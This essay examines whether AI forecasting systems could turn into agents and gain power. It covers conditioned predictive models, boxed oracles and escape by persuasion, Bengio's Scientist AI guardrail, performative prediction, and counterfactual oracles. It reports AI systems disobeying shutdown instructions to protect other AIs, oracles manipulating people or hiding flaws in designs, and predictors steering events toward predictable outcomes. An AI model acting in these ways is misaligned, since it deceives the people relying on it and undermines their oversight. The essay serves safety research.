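Events have mostly supported Gwern. The best AI forecasters of 2026 decide what to search for, so they already choose actions in order to predict, though searching is a long way from running a campaign. The AI companies have gone much further. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents that could do practically any human job. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the magazine that nobody needs such agents to get the benefits of AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000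 Hours, a careers charity, he conceded that the world is demanding and building agents.

To make these agents, developers usually trained a model to predict text and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks, rather than wrapping a predictor in an explicit search. A simple program carries out the commands the model writes and shows it the results. People have turned predictors into agents on a huge scale when doing so was profitable. This is strong evidence for the modest form of the third premise, but not evidence that a predictor will become an agent when nobody tries to make it one.

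### Predicting what an agent would write

A prediction system might come to act through imitation. A model that predicts text has to predict what people will write, and those people have goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what a kind of camera will show, where the camera is the process that collects text from the internet. In this account, a prompt specifies words that the camera has recorded, and the model predicts what comes next.

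They prompted GPT-3.5, an older model, with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The output stated that no single solution exists, which is probably how most documents with that title would begin. When they added that the document was a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the diamond example, the output at least appeared to be an attempt at a solution.

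This suggests a way to get superhuman work from a predictor: describe a document that only a brilliant author could have written, and ask for its contents. But the predictor also has to infer who the author is. Suppose it thinks that AI systems will write 1% of future research reports, that half of theirs will be as good as the one described, and that only one in 1,000 human reports will be. The chance that an AI system wrote this one is then

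(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

If a text's author might be hostile, an accurate prediction of the text could include whatever a hostile author would write, such as a design with a hidden flaw. Anyone who built the design would be carrying out the predicted author's plan, even though the predictor would have no goals of its own.

Hubinger and colleagues recommend prompts that describe situations in which the author is almost certainly human, for example by including a trusted source and a date before advanced AI. The predictor can still give some probability to the date being fake, because a prompt can supply only observations, which may be false. They think careful prompting is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from such models. They don't claim that it works far beyond that level, where a human author becomes implausible.

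Bengio thinks models have already picked up human drives by imitation. He told 80,000 Hours that AI systems have disobeyed instructions to stop people from shutting down other AI systems, which wouldn't obviously earn them any reward but is what a person might do for a friend. Imitation is a reasonable guess about the cause, though other parts of training could also be responsible.

This risk is much smaller for a predictor that gives only probabilities. Such a predictor still has to model people and AI systems with goals, as any good election forecaster does, but a figure such as 30% can convey little of a predicted author's plan. The risk is greater when users ask for essays, designs or code.

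### Hostile hypotheses

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the diamond example, proposed a stranger route in 2016. Solomonoff induction considers every program, and some short programs simulate whole universes. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes, work out that someone elsewhere is using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions, and try to influence those decisions. They could do so by making an easily found part of their universe display the data the user has seen, followed by false data at a crucial moment.

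The method favours the shorter program, however odd or roundabout its contents. The honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and then find the user's camera among everything in it. Suppose each takes 200 bits, for a total of 400. The hostile program also needs 200 bits for its laws, plus, say, 50 to find the display. Its inhabitants would imitate only cameras that matter to important decisions, so picking out the right one might take just 140 more. The hostile program would then total 390 bits, 10 fewer than the honest one, and would get 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times its weight.

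The guarantee for Solomonoff induction limits the damage, but not by enough to be reassuring. The method's total penalty can exceed the honest program's by at most 400 bits. Giving a 0.1% chance to something that then happens adds about 10 bits to the penalty, so the guarantee allows about 40 such mistakes. One might be enough if a government had risked everything on the answer.

These bit counts are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The counts also depend on the choice of programming language, so changing the language can change any such comparison. The inhabitants would have to find out what our cameras show, which could take more resources than they have, and they would need a reason to care. The most practical objection is that no real predictor could run a program that simulates a universe for billions of years. A method that also penalised long running times would give such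 programs hardly any weight.

Given these objections, this route gives us little reason to fear the AI forecasters of 2026. But the argument is a reason not to treat Solomonoff induction as a safe ideal that real systems should approach. A milder version of the problem could also arise in real systems, because a predictor might explain its data by supposing that a hidden agent had arranged them.

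### Oracles

If the danger comes from acting, perhaps people could build a very capable system and only let it answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call such a system an oracle and examine the proposal in their 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box*. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion paper, argues that a safe oracle should be much easier to build than a safe independent agent. Libertarians and communists would disagree about what an agent should do with its power, but they could agree that an oracle should stay confined and answer accurately.

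The main weakness of the box is that an AI could manipulate the people outside it. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in conversations with volunteers, who would earn $10 if they refused to let him out, and he persuaded them to release him in three of five attempts. A superhuman oracle with a goal of its own should be more persuasive, and it could also give people a useful invention with a hidden defect.

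The paper suggests limiting how much information the oracle can give. An answer of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" carries at most 1.6 bits, while a probability to three decimal places carries about 10. Users could also ask several different oracles that can't communicate, since a lie would succeed only if they all told the same one.

Another suggestion is to check 1,000 of the oracle's answers, chosen at random after it has given them. If they are all correct, the oracle is probably wrong less than 0.3% of the time, because one with a higher error rate would pass less than one time in 20. This is useful for detecting common mistakes but not rare deceptive answers. An oracle that gave a deceptive answer to one question in a million would pass 99.9% of the time.

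All these precautions assume that the oracle may have the goal of escaping. It would be better to train a system that never acquires that goal, as Bengio is trying to do.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" in 2025 as an alternative to agents. It would explain the world without trying to change it. People could use it to do research, block dangerous actions by AI agents, and work out how to build more advanced AI safely. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

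The plan starts with training data that records who made each claim and when. From a web page that says the Earth is flat, the system learns that a certain person wrote this on a certain date, instead of learning to continue the page. Its developers write only measurements, proofs and the results of computations as plain facts. The system then has to find the underlying facts that best explain all these records, and for each claim it must consider the possibility that the claim is true. A user who asks whether the Earth is flat should therefore get the probability that it is, not a prediction of what someone would say.

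The other main rule is that training must never reward a prediction for what it causes. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers can't choose one version over another because it has better effects in the world. The system may still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks.

A separate program uses such forecasts as a guardrail. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. The program then has the predictor estimate how likely it is that releasing this figure would lead to harm, compared with saying nothing. The estimate is 30%, so the program withholds the answer. The same check could block an AI agent's proposed actions. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and other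 controls.

In July 2026 the project produced a mathematical argument for its safety. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The random networks that training could start from are grouped by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million.

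The proof is simple, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, which a network is very unlikely to give by accident. They expect C to be modest because nothing in the training rewards harm. But nobody can measure R by trying random networks, since practically none of them would predict well enough to fall into the groups that matter. A small R isn't enough either, because training can find extremely rare networks. Very few random networks can forecast elections, yet training finds them because it rewards accuracy. The safety claim therefore depends on there being no unnoticed link between accuracy and danger.

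Some critics think a prediction system might become a system that acts. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a powerful generator of hypotheses will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could then work like lasting goals. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome. Training on such data therefore doesn't determine how an oracle will behave once people act on its predictions.

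Friedl and colleagues say their impossibility theorem also covers Scientist AI. Bengio's team accepts that it hasn't fully solved the problem of getting a system to reveal what it knows. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a partial solution is enough, because his system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. These positions are compatible, since the theorem rules out certainty and Bengio claims only that failure is very unlikely.

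Another objection is that a system that can't act will be bad at science. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that nobody can learn what causes what from data without making assumptions about causes or running experiments. A reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before their effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. The post's author answered that a system relying on what people have already written would be an index of knowledge rather than a scientist. Scientist AI could suggest experiments for people to run, though, so being unable to act may slow its learning more than it limits what it can learn. In a race against AI systems that run their own experiments, that delay could still make the project fail.

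The same post raises a more basic problem. If someone asked how to cure cancer, the most accurate answer might be to build an AI agent that would find a cure. The guardrail could withhold that answer if it predicted harm, but only while the owner kept the guardrail on.

The safety argument covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues state that it doesn't prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent or cover deliberate misuse. Bengio now plans to build such an agent. He told 80,000 Hours that one can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose what to do. This method is the search in the short program above, with safety added to the value of each outcome.

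The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that critics had once objected to the plan because it made an oracle too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio replied that the real danger is a planner that learns to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, much as the search above picked out the most overrated of 1,000 worthless plans. He would train the planner and the guardrail together as a single network, and keep the planner away from actions whose risks the guardrail can't estimate confidently. This should help if the network's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable, but it would do little against mistakes made with high confidence.

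So far this is mostly theory. LawZero lists an experiment in which existing language models detected when researchers disturbed their internal activity, but it doesn't list a trained Scientist AI. In November, Bengio said in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that the group had shifted to shorter-term goals because AI was advancing faster than he expected. It now wants to show that its training method won't almost systematically produce systems that cheat and hide the cheating.

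Cost is another obstacle. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that adding an equally capable Scientist AI as a monitor would roughly double the computing bill. The version that acts would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which LawZero can't afford. Bengio hopes companies will adopt the method if it proves both safe and competitive, but he expects that governments would still have to regulate companies that chose not to use it.

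Even if the method works, it would prevent only takeovers in which the machine acquires goals that nobody gave it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group is probably more likely to use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship than humans are to lose control of AI by accident, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent the accident.

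## How predictions can change the events they predict

A predictor that only publishes probabilities can still affect the world, because people read its forecasts and react. If developers reward it for accuracy on events that those reactions have changed, it could learn to steer events even without a planner, an ambitious owner or a goal that anyone gave it. That would make it easier to defend the takeover argument's third premise, that a predictor can become something that acts. People's reactions also pose a problem for the obsolescence argument, which assumes that machines' forecasts will stay accurate once many people rely on them. The forecasting contests don't test this assumption, because hardly anyone acts on the forecasts in them.

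### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

*Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) gives the example of a central bank whose prediction of a recession leads companies to build fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely. A prediction that helps to bring about what it predicts is called self-fulfilling. A complaint quoted in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* is that credit scores can work the same way, because a bad score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes the borrower more likely to go broke. Traffic forecasts tend to have the opposite effect, because drivers crowd onto a road that is forecast to be empty.

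In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was hopeless, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, answered that a forecast can change the outcome and still be correct, as long as it equals the outcome it causes (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

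Suppose predicting a big win makes a candidate's supporters complacent, so that a published forecast of p leads to a vote share of 0.66 − 0.2p. A forecast of 60% then leads to a vote share of 54%, but a forecast of 55% leads to exactly 55%. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

A fixed point must exist if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. If R(p) is the vote share that follows a forecast of p, then R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1. The difference R(p) − p is therefore zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1, so it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1.

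The theorem doesn't help anyone find the fixed point, and real economies may not satisfy its conditions. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Sudden jumps in the outcome are also common, because people often act when a forecast crosses a threshold. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some of its patients have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for these patients can be accurate, because any forecast above 70% gets them the care that lowers their risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves their risk at 90%.

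Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can get around such jumps by choosing partly at random between forecasts, and that an algorithm can learn to do this from experience. In the hospital, the predictor could say 70% for five patients in seven and slightly more than 70% for the other two. On average, 70% of the patients would die, as predicted, but the hospital could have cut that to 20% by giving them all extra care. Perdomo concludes that forecasts can match events perfectly and still be bad to publish.

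### A bank that fails because of a forecast

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's estimate, p, of the chance that a bank will fail. Worried customers withdraw their money, and the true chance of failure becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. Only a forecast of 0.5, the fixed point, is right once people have read it.

The expected Brier score, where lower is better, works out to 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p).

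| Published forecast | True chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only honest forecast gets the worst score. A predictor that maximised its score would announce either that the bank was certain to survive or that it was certain to fail, and either announcement would be wrong by ten percentage points. Both get the same score, although the bank will probably survive after the first and collapse after the second.

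A small change would break the tie. If the true chance of failure were 0.12 + 0.8p, predicting certain failure would score 0.08 and predicting certain survival would score 0.12, where lower is better. The best-scoring forecast would then give the bank a 92% chance of failing, compared with 12% if the forecast were survival.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to score well in such cases. A predictor can learn to describe the world more accurately, or it can steer the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. In the bank example, steering improves the score so much because an event with a 50% chance is the hardest to forecast.

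The logarithmic scoring rule makes the forecasts less extreme, but they still don't match the true chance. For the original bank, the best-scoring forecasts are about 4%, at which the true chance is 13%, and about 96%, at which it is 87%.

People's reactions to a forecast can move events away from it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also models an election in which a near-certain prediction of victory keeps the favourite's voters at home and makes the result closer. A confident forecast then makes the event less predictable, so the scoring rule gives the forecaster less reason to exaggerate.

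### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the problem affects every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty in ordinary cases, not only the Brier score. For each rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. If the way people respond to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad range of smooth responses, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest.

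It may still be nearly honest, though. For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, their result implies that

gap between forecast and true chance ≤ s × distance of the forecast from 50%,

where s is the most that the true chance can move for each point of change in the forecast. If s is 0.02, the best-scoring forecast can't be wrong by more than one point. If s is 0.2 and the honest forecast is 30%, the best-scoring forecast is about 23% and the true chance about 29%, a gap of five points. The bank has an s of 0.8, which few real forecasts are likely to have.

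The researchers also looked for a scoring rule that would remove the problem. For yes-or-no questions, they found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes. These rules must penalise an error at some probabilities exponentially more than the same error at others, so a system trained on one could be very inaccurate where the penalties are small. For questions with three or more possible answers, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

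Accuracy also isn't enough when there are several fixed points. In the researchers' example of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if published. The scoring rules designed to keep forecasts accurate still give the best score to either the highest or the lowest of the three. A predictor trained on such a rule would give a nearly accurate forecast, but its choice of forecast would also determine how likely the bank was to survive.

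### Predict-O-Matic

The AI researcher Abram Demski wrote a short story, *The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic*, about a forecasting system whose makers want it only to be accurate. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarises how it goes wrong. Its answers start to shape events: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." The system may also push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. The narrator thinks of George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, a future that could be forecast reliably.

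An engineer in the story replies that the system just estimates what will happen. It doesn't treat its answer as something separate from the event that it could vary to get a better result. On this view, the machine doesn't compare the world in which it predicts a rise with the world in which it predicts a fall.

Steering can also arise when the developers make this comparison instead of the machine. Imagine two versions of the bank predictor, each publishing forecasts for its own set of banks. One always forecasts 50% and scores 0.25. The other has a quirk that makes it forecast 90%. Its forecasts raise the true chance of failure to 82%, and it scores 0.15. The company keeps the version with the better record, makes slightly altered copies and repeats the test. After enough rounds, the remaining version will forecast something close to 0% or 100%, without anyone having planned a bank failure.

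### What training would have to reward

The result in the last paragraph depends on the company judging each version by events that the version's own forecasts had influenced. Exaggeration would not improve a version's score if both versions had to predict the same outcomes. If the company published only the 50% forecasts and tested both versions on the same banks, half of the banks would fail. The version that says 90% would then score 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 for the version that says 50%. If the company published the 90% forecasts instead, a version that said 82% would beat the one that said 90%.

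Ordinary retraining has a similar effect. If the newspaper publishes 20%, the true chance becomes 26%. A predictor retrained on those results forecasts 26%, which raises the true chance to 31%, and this repeats until both numbers settle at 50%. The forecasts still change the world along the way, but the process moves towards a forecast that matches the resulting chance, rather than the one with the best score. When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the process reaches. In Hudson's hospital, the forecast never settles because each retraining moves it back across the threshold.

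Some developers already train language models on the outcomes of real events. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model writes pairs of forecasts with its reasoning. The method ranks the forecasts in each pair by how close they came to what happened, then trains the model to produce more forecasts like the better one. Because it compares both forecasts with the same event, neither can rank higher by having changed that event. The method therefore seems safe from the problem, although it was designed to improve accuracy.

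Hudson lists other ways a system could come to steer the events it predicts. It might search for the answer with the best expected score, or developers might select among populations of systems, as in the bank example. Economic competition could also favour steering. If customers choose between forecasting companies by their records, and each company covers different markets, a company whose forecasts happen to make its markets more predictable will look more skilful. A system trained only on historical data could also start to account for its own influence once people begin to use it.

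The period over which developers judge a system also matters. A system gains from making next year's questions easier if developers reward its accuracy over many years, but not if they reward each answer separately. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that making the world more predictable could be a good strategy for an AI that maximised its long-term accuracy. Rubi and Johannes go further, suggesting that because life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under a hostile machine's control.

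For that to happen, the predictor would need to influence a great many events, and its training would have to reward the combined effect. The forecasters of 2026 have nothing like that influence, but influence grows with trust. A forecast on an obscure website has an s close to zero, while one from a system that every depositor consults could have an s close to the bank's 0.8. If people came to rely on machines as the obsolescence argument recommends, the machines' past accuracy would become a poorer guide to their future performance, and developers would have more reason to check what the training rewards.

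### Evidence from experiments

Hudson produced the effect deliberately in small neural networks. Each network predicted the results of eight possible actions, a simulated decision-maker chose an action based largely on those predictions, and the training took account of how the predictions affected the choice. With ordinary scoring, the networks became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, because they influenced it to choose predictable ones. They became less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. The experiment confirms that networks can learn to steer decisions when training rewards it, but it provides little evidence about how often real training does so.

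No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested directly whether a language model that forecasts public events learns to steer them. In the closest experiment, Blandfort and Pawar (2026, *Strangers to Themselves*) asked models to predict how often they would do things like give in to pushback or misuse a tool. The predictions correlated at only 0.04 with what the models went on to do. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" rather than about itself did just as well, at 0.28.

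They then trained models on records of their own behaviour. This taught the models to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but it also changed the behaviour they were predicting. This doesn't show that the models changed their behaviour to make their predictions come true, because the same network produces both the predictions and the behaviour, and training it on one could easily disturb the other. But it does show that a developer can't assume a model's behaviour will stay the same while it is being trained to predict that behaviour.

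A direct test would be easy to design. A company could collect 2,000 forecasts of events that people can influence, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. If publication made no difference, about the same share of events should happen in each half, and the standard error of the difference would be at most 2.2 percentage points. Comparing the halves separately for high and low forecasts would show whether publication pushed events towards the forecasts. To learn whether training had taught the model to exploit this effect, the company would also have to compare models trained on published forecasts with models trained on secret ones.

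### Rewarding only the forecasts nobody reads

The best-known remedy is the counterfactual oracle, a design that rewards the system only when its answer stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding a small, randomly chosen share of answers. An automatic system scores each hidden answer once the outcome is known. For all other questions, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. It can't improve its score by influencing readers, so its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

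The obvious drawback is that people do see most of the answers. Suppose the bank would have a 20% chance of failing if no forecast were published. The oracle's forecast is 20%, the newspaper prints it, and the true chance rises to 26%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with 26 imaginary companies. When the forecast was hidden, the companies' profits ran from 25 down to 0. When it was public, a company made 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 and was predicted to make 6 made 7.8 instead. A small neural network learned to predict the hidden profits almost perfectly, but its error on the public ones persisted.

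This drawback can be an advantage for warnings. Someone who asks about the risk of an epidemic wants to know what would happen without a warning, so that people can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and proposes a version in which the answers are hidden only inside the model that the machine uses for planning. The operators could then read every real answer, but they would depend on that model being right.

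Learning is also slow in the original design. If the operators hide one answer in 100, they need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. They must also avoid asking a hidden question again. If the oracle can predict that they will put the same question to a second oracle, its best answer depends on the second oracle's answer, and this brings back the influence the design was meant to remove.

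Rubi and Johannes point out that rival companies could cause the same trouble without meaning to. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of computer chips. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people did read the other's. The only stable pair of answers may be a self-fulfilling prediction that neither oracle would have made alone. One company's precautions are not enough if other companies ask similar oracles similar questions.

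### Making predictors compete

Hudson's remedy is to have two predictors forecast the result of each available action, then score each predictor by how much it beats the other. The hospital example shows why one predictor isn't enough. An honest predictor says that a patient has a 20% chance of dying with extra care and a 90% chance without it. The hospital gives the care, and the predictor's expected Brier score is 0.16. If the predictor instead says the chance of dying is 95% with care and 90% without, the hospital withholds the care and the expected score improves to 0.09. Nobody can check the false 95% forecast, because the patient never gets the extra care.

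If an honest rival also makes predictions, and the hospital believes whichever predictor predicts the better result for each action, the hospital gives the care. The predictor that said 95% then scores 0.72, much worse than the rival's 0.16. Even if it had steered the hospital towards the more predictable action, both predictors would have found that action easier to forecast, so its score relative to the rival's would have been no better.

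Hudson proves that when the predictors have the same information, the hospital always gets the action it prefers, and that only zero-sum scoring of this kind can guarantee this without building in the hospital's preferences. Such honesty is therefore unlikely to appear by accident. In the experiments with small networks, competitive scoring prevented steering and also removed it from networks that had already learned it.

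The weak point is the assumption that the predictors have equal information. A predictor that knows more than its rival about one treatment benefits if the hospital chooses that treatment. Hudson's networks stayed honest when their predictions differed slightly, but they were two versions of one small model, not systems built by rival companies with different data. The hospital also has to list its options in enough detail. If "extra care" covers both a good drug and a bad one, the forecasts may still influence which drug the hospital picks.

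### Training on forecasts that never mattered

Developers could also train a system only on events that its forecasts could not have affected, such as those in historical records. Bengio and colleagues make this a rule for their Scientist AI. They call such a predictor disinterested because it doesn't favor any of the outcomes its predictions could bring about.

Such training removes the direct reward for steering, and it is easy to do because old data are plentiful. Its main drawback is that a predictor that has never seen people react to its forecasts has to work out their reactions from other evidence, such as how they reacted to economists. If it gets this wrong, its public forecasts will be least accurate on the questions where they most affect the outcome. If the developers correct it with the results of its published forecasts, they bring back the feedback they were trying to avoid.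 They could reduce this problem by comparing alternative forecasts with the same outcomes, as in the bank example.

In Hudson's experiments, training that ignored the effect of forecasts on events reduced steering in networks that had already learned it, but competition between two slightly different predictions reduced it faster. A developer who suspects that a system has learned to steer may therefore need to do more than stop rewarding steering.

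Even a disinterested predictor influences events when several different forecasts would each be accurate if published. If announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would make that number accurate, an accident of the predictor's training may determine which one it gives. That is safer than choosing the number for a purpose, but the depositors' money still depends on the number. Before printing a forecast, the newspaper could ask what would happen under each possible one, but someone would then have to decide which outcome to bring about.

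## How much power a better predictor would gain

Suppose a system predicts much better than people and can act on its predictions, either by itself or through an owner. The takeover argument's fourth premise is that this lead would give the system or its owner decisive power, meaning enough to prevail over everyone else's resistance. The obsolescence argument doesn't depend on this premise, because a machine that prices insurance better than an underwriter can take the underwriter's job without having that kind of power.

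The value of an advantage in prediction depends on what its holder wants to use it for. The gain is easiest to calculate when the goal is money, because there is a formula.

### Turning forecasts into money

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire and can still bet at the old odds. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should bet everything, doubling their money each game. If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives the highest average winnings, but the gambler will eventually go broke. Kelly therefore looked for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run.

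In a prediction market, a contract costs m dollars and pays one dollar if the event happens. A bettor who puts the chance at p, higher than m, spends a fraction f of their wealth on these contracts. If the event happens, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1 − f + f/m, and if it doesn't, by 1 − f. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the average growth per bet is

g = p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

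Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the best stake:

f = (p − m)/(1 − m).

With this stake, a win multiplies wealth by p/m and a loss multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − m), which gives

g = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

A bettor with a calibrated belief of 60% at a price of 50% should stake 20% of their wealth. Each win then multiplies that wealth by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8, so g is about 0.02, or 2% per bet. After 100 independent bets with the expected 60 wins, the bettor has about 7.5 times the original sum. But there is about an 18% chance of 55 wins or fewer, in which case the bettor loses money.

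The growth rate is also the bettor's expected lead over the market price on the logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses to compare bots with professionals. In theory, even a modest lead in accuracy soon compounds into a large gain. On questions priced at 50%, a machine at the lowest of Alexander's three ceilings would gain 4% per bet, or about 53-fold over 100 bets. A machine at the highest ceiling would gain 12% per bet, or about 160,000-fold over 100 bets.

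Overconfidence can eliminate the gain. If the bettor believes 60% and stakes 20%, but the true chance is 55%, wealth doesn't grow. If the market is right and the true chance is 50%, wealth shrinks by 2% per bet.

### Why the fortune stops growing

One of the developers behind the forecasting company Preseen told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The Hindustan Times reports a total of $1.94 million, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

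That is a gain of about 55,000-fold, but it doesn't require anything close to foreknowledge. A bettor who could always stake the ideal amount would need about 540 independent bets at a gain of 2% per bet, or fewer than three a day. A machine can look for bets in hundreds of markets a week. The case is also extreme, and anyone near the top of such a ranking has probably been lucky as well as skilful. FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi started at $100,000 in June and had gained 6% by September.

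Alexander asked the developer whether he could make another 55,000-fold gain in the next seven months, which would leave him with more than $100 billion. The developer said no, because there is only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what remained.

Kalshi's markets are thin, so a bettor can often put in only a few thousand dollars before the price moves. Kelly described a similar case, in which a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His money then grows linearly instead of exponentially. If bets are capped at $5,000, the bettor with the 60% belief reaches the cap once they have $25,000. From then on each bet earns $1,000 on average, and 100 bets earn $100,000, whether the bettor has $50,000 or $50 million.

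A better predictor's advantage also shrinks as it wins. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that if every trader stakes by Kelly's formula, the market price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose one trader correctly believes 60% and everyone else believes 50%. When that trader owns 1% of the money, the price is 50.1% and the trader's wealth grows by 2% per bet. By the time the trader owns half the money, the price is 55% and growth has fallen to 0.5%. Traders can only win money from each other, so one who starts with 1% of it can multiply their wealth by at most 100. The paper proves this limit in the same way as the guarantee for Solomonoff induction, with the traders' wealth in place of the programs' weights.

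Real markets aren't closed, because new bettors keep bringing in money. According to a Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets*, monthly trading on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket grew from $1.8 billion to $24.2 billion in a year. On Polymarket, 0.1% of accounts, fewer than 2,000, took 67% of the profits. Those accounts have made nearly half a billion dollars since late 2022, or roughly $250,000 each, which is a good income but too little to buy much power.

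A newcomer with better forecasts would have to take that money from traders who already use machines. One professional on Kalshi revises his bids and offers 30 times a second. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that Kalshi also courts quantitative trading firms and hedge funds.

Stock and bond markets could absorb far more money. FutureSearch told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25%, though he notes that this could be luck. But rivals are stronger in these markets, and large orders move prices. Authorities can also change the rules, as they did after automated trading apparently contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010. Money in a bank is useful only while banks and courts honour the owner's claim to it. A government that felt threatened by a trader could freeze the account, so a trader seeking power would have to convert the money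 into something else before anyone reacted.

### Predicting someone who tosses a coin

Taking control also means outwitting particular people, and the game of matching pennies shows a limit to how much prediction helps with that. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. A player who decides by tossing the coin will win half the time on average against any opponent, even one who perfectly understands the player's mind.

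Most people don't toss the coin. In 1953 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a machine that played this game at Bell Labs. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes his account. The machine tracked whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed sides in between, which makes eight situations. For each situation, it recorded whether the player then switched or stayed. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. Someone who always switched after a win followed by a loss would soon start losing those rounds.

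Shannon had simplified a machine by his colleague D. W. Hagelbarger, and LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* reproduces the method in a few lines of code. The method works because people find it extremely hard to choose at random, as Satat explains in *Mind Reader*. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (2019) describes a more modern algorithm that keeps revising its model of how the opponent thinks, and that beat most of its human opponents. If a machine can guess someone's choice 60% of the time and they play for even stakes, Kelly's formula gives a growth rate of 2% a round for the owner's money.

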